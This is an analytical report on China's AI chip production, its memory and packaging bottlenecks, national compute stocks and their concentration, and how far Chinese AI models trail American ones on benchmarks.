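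Packaging becomes harder with Huawei's later chips. The company plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will probably be only about 20% denser, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from using more silicon. If nothing else in the design improved, the 970 would need 3.3 times the logic area of the 950, about 2,700 square millimetres instead of 800.

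Every extra part in a package adds a chance of failure. If each part goes in correctly 98% of the time, a package with two logic dies and four memory stacks works 89% of the time, and one with seven logic dies and eight memory stacks works 74% of the time. The larger package also contains more of the scarce memory, so each failure wastes more of it. China has long experience in packaging, through companies such as JCET and Tongfu, and Epoch AI considers it one of the country's relative strengths.

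### How much of the gap comes from memory

Epoch AI counts several memory sources for 2026, and each supports a different kind of chip. The table adds the computing power and memory bandwidth each source would provide.

| Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of arithmetic | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM (950PR) | 750,000 | 375,000 | 43% | 31% |
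| Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 (910C) | 430,000 | 344,000 | 39% | 36% |
| Chinese HBM (950DT) | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% | 25% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 (950DT) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% | 8% |

Foreign HBM therefore accounts for 44% of Huawei's expected output by either measure, and most of it comes from a stockpile that Huawei cannot replenish. To see what Huawei could sustain, Epoch AI also models a case in which it has only Chinese HBM. The model starts with the number of DRAM wafers that manufacturers use for HBM, allows for losses, and converts the result into chips. Its main inputs are these:

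| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafers for HBM, per month at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

The wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis. In the model, XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers will want more of it.

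The estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of that year, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Accounting for these two facts reduces the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT runs a few months early or late, the estimate could change considerably.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much arithmetic speed per gigabyte, and 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197. In 2028, Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much compute, with 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much arithmetic speed per gigabyte.

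If Huawei somehow had Nvidia's memory supply in 2026, the gap would shrink from about 200 times to 2.7. If it instead matched Nvidia's arithmetic per gigabyte, the gap would still be 73 times. By 2028, either change would help about equally. Logarithms express this as shares, because they turn a product into a sum:

**log 73 ÷ (log 73 + log 2.7) = 1.86 ÷ 2.29 ≈ 81%**

Memory supply thus explains about four fifths of the gap in 2026 and about half in 2028.

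If we count chips instead of gigabytes, using Huawei's total production from all memory sources, quantity explains only about 42% of the gap. This differs from the gigabyte result partly because the chip count includes the 750,000 chips without HBM and those with foreign HBM. The rest of the difference arises because an average Nvidia chip in the model holds about three times as much HBM as a 96 GB 950DT. That extra memory counts as higher quality per chip when the unit is chips, but as larger supply when the unit is gigabytes.

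| How output is measured | Nvidia's lead in supply | Nvidia's lead per unit | Total gap | Share due to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, counting chips, all sources, 2026 | 3.9× | 6.6× | 26× | 42% |
| Arithmetic, counting chips, Chinese HBM only, 2026 | 25× | 7.8× | about 190× | 61% |
| Arithmetic, counting gigabytes, Chinese HBM only, 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | about 200× | 81% |
| Arithmetic, counting gigabytes, Chinese HBM only, 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× | 52% |
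| Bandwidth, counting gigabytes, Chinese HBM only, 2026 | 73× | 0.96× | 71× | all |
| Bandwidth, counting gigabytes, Chinese HBM only, 2028 | 11× | 2.9× | 32× | 69% |

While memory is scarce, limits on production are better measured in gigabytes of memory than in chips, because Huawei has to divide a fixed supply of memory among its chips. The chip is still the better unit for comparing buyers' hardware.

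The last two rows measure output in memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model writes answers. Huawei does better by this measure. Its chips deliver slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's in 2026, so the whole gap comes from supply. In 2028, supply still accounts for more than two thirds of the gap. A country that mainly wants to run models would therefore gain more from additional memory than the arithmetic figures imply.

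The 9-fold figure for 2028 depends heavily on the memory in Nvidia's unfinished Rubin Ultra chip. According to early reports, the chip would have a terabyte, but Nvidia is now considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce everywhere. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. With a terabyte, the chip would have four times as much memory for the same computing power, and Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte would be closer to 2.3-fold. The ratio therefore reflects how sparingly Nvidia uses memory as well as how good its logic is. Huawei could also economise on memory, but it would need more logic in each package, and SMIC's wafer production might then become the limit.

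Huawei also can't tell from the shares what to improve next. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will limit the number of Ascends through 2028. If that's right, extra logic wafers would add no chips even in 2028, when weak logic accounts for half of the gap with Nvidia. If logic or packaging runs short before memory does, Huawei will produce less than the model predicts.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s a year, only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

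### Other estimates

Estimates of Chinese production differ by a factor of four even for 2025. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire reports that sources familiar with Huawei's plans gave 300,000 to 400,000. His own median case for the year is 400,000, and his aggressive case is 800,000. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), which covers all Chinese vendors, forecasts 2.12 million high-end chips for 2026, a 136% increase that implies about 900,000 in 2025.

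| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all of China | 200,000 | |
| McGuire, Huawei | 400,000 to 800,000 | 1 to 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
| DIGITIMES, all Chinese vendors | about 900,000 | 2.12 million, more than half from Huawei |
| Epoch AI, Huawei | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Patel and colleagues call the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Their own figure would be easier to reconcile with it if officials had left out chips with Taiwanese dies, but there's no direct evidence that they did. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the firm's September study forecast a similar number for 2026. The figures from Epoch AI and DIGITIMES are also hard to reconcile, because together they would leave only about 100,000 chips in 2025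 for Cambricon and every other Chinese designer.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. The two forecasts of Huawei's output still seem to conflict, since Patel and colleagues predicted a fall without new smuggling. The difference comes mainly from the 950PR, which uses memory that they considered unsuitable for leading models, and from leftover foreign HBM. They also calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. If so, the memory shortage prevented Huawei from making most of the chips that its supply of logic would have allowed.

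The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026 (cited in Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). At 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. All of these figures leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Even in McGuire's aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, it produces about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

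### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's long-term plan to compensate for weak logic is to spread circuits over several stacked layers of silicon, a technique it calls LogicFolding and announced in May (Huawei, 2026). It expects its best chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, although the transistors themselves would stay at the 5-to-7-nanometre level. Folding also shortens the wires between parts of a circuit, so signals arrive sooner and use less energy.

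The first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in Huawei's Mate 90 phones in autumn 2026. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes two dies joined directly by their copper contacts, a method called hybrid bonding. SMIC apparently makes the upper die on its newest process and the lower die on the previous one. Each main block of the processor spans both dies, with most of the fast core's execution units on top and its nearest memory directly underneath.

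LogicFolding improves each chip but reduces the number of chips that SMIC can make. Huawei reports that density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, but this figure counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives each die an area of about 121 square millimetres, almost the same as the single die of an earlier Kirin. Huawei therefore uses twice as much silicon to get about 50% more transistors, and the number of transistors per square millimetre of wafer has fallen from 155 million to about 119 million.

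Huawei reports that its new chip uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher clock speed, but a user cannot get both gains at once. Epoch AI notes that Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip running more slowly and at a lower voltage than the old one.

Yield makes folding much harder for AI chips than for phone chips. If 70% of phone dies work and Huawei bonds them without sorting out the bad ones, both dies in a stack work 49% of the time. For 400 mm² dies, the share would be about 12%, and for 800 mm² dies only 1% or 2%, even if every bond succeeded. Manufacturers can avoid much of this loss by testing dies and bonding only the good ones, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers, bad dies included. Heat is another obstacle, because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds.

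These problems help explain why Huawei is starting with phones. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend chip, the 990, for around 2030, according to an updated version of its technical paper described in TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) gives 2030 or 2031 for more aggressive forms of folding in Ascend chips.

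Other companies also stack logic or plan to. TSMC proposed a similar technique in 2018 and began mass production in 2022. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using a 1.6-nanometre process. Epoch AI calculates that Feynman would have nearly four times the transistor density of Huawei's 2028 chip. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* argues that little in Huawei's idea is new and warns of rising costs, heat and gaps in design software.

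China has some of what it needs to stack chip layers. The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, and US export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. But the controls do cover some of the tools for making the vertical connections that chips with three or more layers need. Huawei forecasts that transistor density will rise only slowly until 2030, when it reaches 292 million per square millimetre, and then jump to 400 million in 2031. Two layers at today's density could hold at most about 310 million, so the jump probably requires a third layer or much denser circuits.

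## How much compute countries hold and how concentrated it is

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much compute each year as Nvidia. The gap in installed compute is smaller, with China holding perhaps a tenth as much as America, because Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips that they bought before the bans or smuggled in later. Nobody has a complete count of either country's stock. Analysts estimate it from company filings, court cases and satellite images, and their totals differ partly because they count different things.

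### From three to one to ten to one

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used SemiAnalysis data to project that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. AI labs and the largest cloud companies would hold 13.3 million of the American chips, and smaller data-centre firms the rest. The Chinese total consists of 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, 790,000 A800s and H800s, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. It excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

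In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American lead in compute at somewhere between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They don't show how they got there, but weighting the CSIS chips by performance gives a similar answer. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, an A800 as 0.32, an H800 as 1, and an Ascend as 0.34 or 0.77 depending on the model. If the mix of models within each group matches ChinaTalk's estimates, China's 4.6 million chips come to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 0.41 each. A tenfold lead then requires the average American chip to equal 1.3 H100s:

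**3.1 times as many chips × 3.2 times the performance per chip ≈ 10**

An average of 1.3 H100-equivalents per chip is plausible for a fleet that mixes Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, with older Nvidia chips and chips that Google and Amazon design.

The ratio also depends on whether a country's total includes compute its companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have sold 20 million H100-equivalents. By ChinaTalk's own count, about 1.8 million are in China, and Chinese companies rent another million abroad. The table uses these figures. Its split of the remainder between America and its partners is based on the Institute for Progress's assumption that American buyers get three quarters of the chips that don't go to China.

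| What counts | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, by CSIS's count | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1× |
| H100-equivalents in China, against all others in the world | 18.2 million | 1.8 million | 10× |
| H100-equivalents in China, against American buyers' share | 13.6 million | 1.8 million | 7.5× |
| The same, with rented chips moved to China's side | 12.9 million | 2.8 million | 4.5× |

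On these figures, a ten-to-one US lead over China means counting every chip in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia as American, and none of the chips China rents as Chinese. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses 9 to 1, and Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* uses roughly 7 to 1. These differences could matter in law. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that Representative John Moolenaar wanted to allow chip exports only while the American lead was at least 10 to 1. Under such a rule, whether Nvidia may export any chips could depend on which row of this table is used.

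### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk added up every way that a Chinese company can get hold of an AI chip.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
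| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** | |

The range for the total is the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. All four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction for the total to reach either extreme. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and their estimates were nearly the same. ChinaTalk later gave the combined result as 2.5 to 2.8 million. That range is much narrower than the uncertainty in either method, so some of the agreement is probably luck.

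Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's compute, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. Before the bans, Chinese buyers got roughly 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, followed by almost 1.5 million H20s. The H20s make up three quarters of these imported chips but half of their arithmetic capacity. In memory bandwidth, though, they equal about 1.8 million H100s. By that measure, the H20s alone match ChinaTalk's total for all the chips in China, which gives the country a large capacity for running models.

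Huawei accounts for 78% of the compute from Chinese-designed chips, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine smaller designers, including Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, have together sold 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but these average only 0.17 of an H100's compute.

ChinaTalk counts about 4.4 million legal and domestic chips in China, close to CSIS's 4.6 million, but the CSIS mix provides over a third more compute (1.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.4 million). ChinaTalk counts less than a third as many A800s and H800s and a third fewer Ascends, and it adds weak chips from smaller designers.

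#### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's 2024 figure comes from CNAS, another Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumed these were mostly H100s and H200s. For 2025, it ran a simulation that picked random values for the unknown quantities 200,000 times, and the median result was 312,000 H100-equivalents. That was 30% higher than the median of 240,000 it had before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

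Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's median is higher because much smuggling goes undetected. Nanos and colleagues report 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, equivalent to perhaps 1.3 million H100s. That would be near the top of Epoch AI's range, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

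Counting smuggled chips could also overstate how useful they are. Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

#### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk calls its figure for rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". It totalled the data centres that Chinese companies reportedly built or use abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, then scaled that up to allow for unreported sites. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

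*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese customers could be renting between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on the capacity that American labs leave unrented, so the top of the range is a ceiling and is weak evidence of actual rentals. The author thinks the low end is more likely if press reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances takes time. One reader objected, with good reason, that this delay is hardly a barrier. A developer can send its data and code to Malaysia once and run the whole job there. Distance would slow training only if the developer split one run between countries. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The American rule on remote access has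 been another obstacle since November 2026.

Rented chips matter more in recent forecasts. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Institute for Progress estimated in October that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and would have 8.8 million in 2027. (CSIS's figure of 4.6 million matches only by coincidence, because it counts chips, not H100-equivalents.) Rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, accounting for 43% of the increase. American-designed chips would supply about 65% of the 2027 total. The Institute for Progress made this forecast before the remote-access rule took effect, so the rented part is the most likely to fall short.

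#### The official count

Chinese officials publish their own total in exaFLOP/s, each equal to 1,000 petaFLOP/s. The industry ministry counted 2,185 at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). The June total equals 2.2 million H100s if the ministry used 16-bit speeds and 1.1 million if it used 8-bit speeds. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit speeds, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

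The growth is harder to believe. A rise of 177% implies a total of about 790 exaFLOP/s in mid-2025, so China would have added the equivalent of 800,000 H100s in the next six months. That is almost as much compute as ChinaTalk counts in all the chips Chinese designers have ever sold. Officials may have widened the count or mixed number formats.

The choice of number format also skews a comparison by CSIS. It estimated that five American labs had 8,840 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024, about 30 times what the Chinese government wanted from a national computing network by 2025. The estimate assumes 4 petaFLOP/s for each H100, the chip's "sparse" 8-bit peak. At the ordinary 16-bit speed, the same chips provide about 2,190 exaFLOP/s, or seven times the Chinese target.

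### What one training run needs

A total of 1.8 or 2.8 million means little until it is set against a job. Take a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a few times larger than the biggest runs at the end of 2024. If a developer achieves 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, then in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes

**989×10¹² × 0.40 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 3.42×10²¹ FLOP**

and the run needs

**5×10²⁶ ÷ 3.42×10²¹ ≈ 146,000 H100s**

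That is 8% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has, or 5% if rented chips are included. The same run would take about 240,000 Huawei 910Cs at the 30% utilisation that Huawei's Pangu team reached. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. China as a whole therefore has enough chips for several such runs at once, and the difficulty is getting enough of them into one place under one developer's control.

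According to CSIS, "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." It compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country doesn't need as many weapons as its rival. If one Chinese lab could match the largest American training runs, the remaining gap in national compute would matter much less. CSIS thinks China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips and later expand them to between 300,000 and 500,000. It expects this strategy of concentrating chips to fail eventually, once a single model requires millions of them.

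### How widely China's chips are spread

China has built AI data centres in many places. By mid-2024, companies and local governments had built or announced more than 250, according to a Chinese government-affiliated institute cited in Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). The report identifies more than 750 exaFLOP/s of projected capacity. Spread evenly over 250 sites, that would be 3 exaFLOP/s each, or about 3,000 H100s at 16 bits. Construction has since moved further from the big cities. Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties have won investments from some major cities, amid worries about overbuilding.

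A few sites are much bigger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips there, so they estimated it in steps:

- They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs in satellite images and calculated how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw.
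- They excluded one of the campus's three zones, where the buildings have too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The other two have four finished buildings, with room for 286 megawatts of computers.
- They looked for signs that each building was running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured "ghosts" in the image where a fan was turning. Three of the four were in use.
- They assumed that Huawei filled each building with chips it had sold about four months earlier, and that the racks were about 76% full, the reported rate for the area.

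Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year but only 141,000 in early 2028.

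Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) gives 123,000 H100-equivalents for another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, and projects 388,000 for late 2027. At 123,000, the largest known Chinese site has about 11% of the compute of Colossus 2. If the Bayin Ulanqab campus uses only 910Cs, as Epoch AI believes, it and Horinger together hold more than a quarter of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Huawei's best chips are therefore more concentrated than one would expect from the hundreds of small data centres.

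The next table shows how long the run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would take at each site.

| Location | H100-equivalents | Days at 40% utilisation | Days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 181 | 241 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 119 | 159 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million | 13 | 17 |
| All chips in China, if they could work together | 1.8 million | 8 | 11 |

Dispersal therefore doesn't prevent a run of this size. The operator of the VNET campus could finish one in four to five months if it used the site for nothing else and the network worked well enough. But a run ten times as large would take more than three years there, while Colossus 2 could finish it in a little over four months. The size of the largest single site therefore matters more as frontier runs grow.

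According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents, a level Horinger reached two years later. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 2027 projection for the VNET campus is within the range that CSIS thought China could reach, but if the record kept doubling at the same pace, the largest site by then would have about 3 million H100-equivalents.

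Satellite searches can miss clusters. CSIS warns that China might hide large ones in industrial areas such as aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would not stand out. Nobody has published the locations of most of the smuggled Nvidia chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips together have eight times the computing power of those at Horinger, so a few hidden clusters could change the ranking of Chinese sites.

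Ownership of China's AI compute is probably less scattered than the data centres that house it. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, map more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 60 operators, but find that the largest cloud company leases a fifth of national capacity. If that company also had a fifth of the AI compute in China, it would have 360,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the example run needs. Splitting them across several sites would still be awkward for training, but much less so for experiments, serving users or generating attempts in reinforcement learning.

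American compute is far more concentrated than China's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the data-centre power capacity the company disclosed. That is almost as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. If the Chinese government could pool every chip in the country, it would have about as much compute as OpenAI, and more if it could add the rented chips. One objection Parrack lists to relying on America's ninefold lead is that China might pool its compute when the United States could not.

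Pooling chips on that scale would be very difficult. They are already in use, so the government would have to take them from companies that are serving customers. The chips also come in at least a dozen types with different software, and many are slow H20s. A plan to give one developer 150,000 good chips is much more realistic, and the VNET campus suggests that a large company can almost do this without the government's help.

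### Countries that import all their chips

Most countries have no AI chip designer comparable to Huawei. Those with access to American exports can buy the same chips as an American company, so chip quality rarely limits their compute. It depends instead on how many chips they can afford, power and get permission to import.

An importing country would need about 58,000 B300s for the run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $2.3 billion. They would draw about 120 megawatts, at roughly 2 kilowatts each. The VNET campus draws 221 megawatts and has less computing power. So a country that has no chip industry but is allowed to buy chips freely can get more than twice as much compute per megawatt as a Chinese company using Huawei's 910Cs.

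Everlyn and colleagues give the total power capacity of data centres in each region at the end of 2026. The figures include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones.

| Region | Capacity, gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 | 50% |
| China | more than 24 | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | about 15 | 14% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | about 14 | 13% |
| Latin America | about 2 | 2% |

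China has 43% as much data-centre power as the United States but roughly a tenth of the compute, which fits the view that chips limit it more than electricity does. The position is different in importing regions such as Latin America, where the 120 megawatts for one training run would be 6% of all data-centre capacity, and most of that capacity already serves banks, shops and websites. A rich government there could manage a single run, but keeping up with companies that build a gigawatt at a time would mean adding half the region's present capacity for one site.

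If American buyers have three quarters of the chips outside China, the importers together have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times the amount in China. But these chips belong to companies in dozens of countries, so no single importer is likely to come close to China's total.

Permission to buy chips can be the tightest limit, because it applies regardless of a country's money and power. Under the American quotas that never took effect, the basic allowance for most countries was the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. The example run would have taken ten months even if a country had devoted its entire allowance to it. A volume cap would have directly limited these countries' compute, while a threshold on chip quality would have made little difference as long as they could buy enough chips below it.

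A country that hosts chips also may not be able to use them. The cluster in Johor would count as Malaysian by location, might count as American by owner, and would count as Chinese by user. Malaysia gets the construction work and supplies the electricity, but its own companies can use the chips only if the operator rents them some. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. How much partners' data centres add to American strength depends on who rents them.

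## How far a shortage of compute has held back Chinese AI

China has about a tenth as much compute as the United States, but in 2026 its best models trailed the best public American ones by only two to eight months, depending on the test. Developers made up much of the difference with efficient methods, foreign chips and the outputs of American models. By late 2026 the United States was restricting several of these, and Chinese companies were reporting delays.

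### Measuring the lag

Analysts usually express the gap as the time since an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese one. Epoch AI calculates this for every day since 2023, using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Through the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and never less than four. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

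*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap on the day a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in those 29 days.

The lag on release day is therefore shorter than the daily average. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each is 80 days (2.6 months) behind when it comes out, midway between the lags of K3.1 Pro and its predecessor. The company's lag grows from 2.6 months to 8.6 before the next release, and averages 5.6.

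The choice of tests can matter even more. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind, but CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, chosen so that this formula fits the results as well as possible:

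**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))**

It then checks when American models reached the same ability. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of the nine are private, so they are harder for developers to prepare for. On one of the private tests, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics tests the two models were within three points of each other, because both solved nearly everything. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

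Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the two countries' top models. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

Government testers have also measured Chinese models' hacking skills separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag in hacking than overall. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covered a newer model in December.

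| Test | Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| AISI, hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
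| AISI, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. K3's release did convince some observers that China had caught up, including Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

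AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and has broadly held since. But a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models, most of the best of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. After the first reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI measured progress of 14 points a year, a rate at which eight points would take about seven months. The frontier has apparently moved faster in 2026, so the same difference in ability now takes fewer months to cover.

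### Why a tenfold gap can mean a lag of months

Suppose developers in two countries know the same methods, but the leader puts R times as much compute into its best model. The follower's lag is then the time in which the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of R:

**lag in years = log R ÷ log G**

G is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is hardware growth multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result each year, G is about 6.6. A tenfold gap in compute then means a lag of 15 months, and a threefold gap means a lag of seven months.

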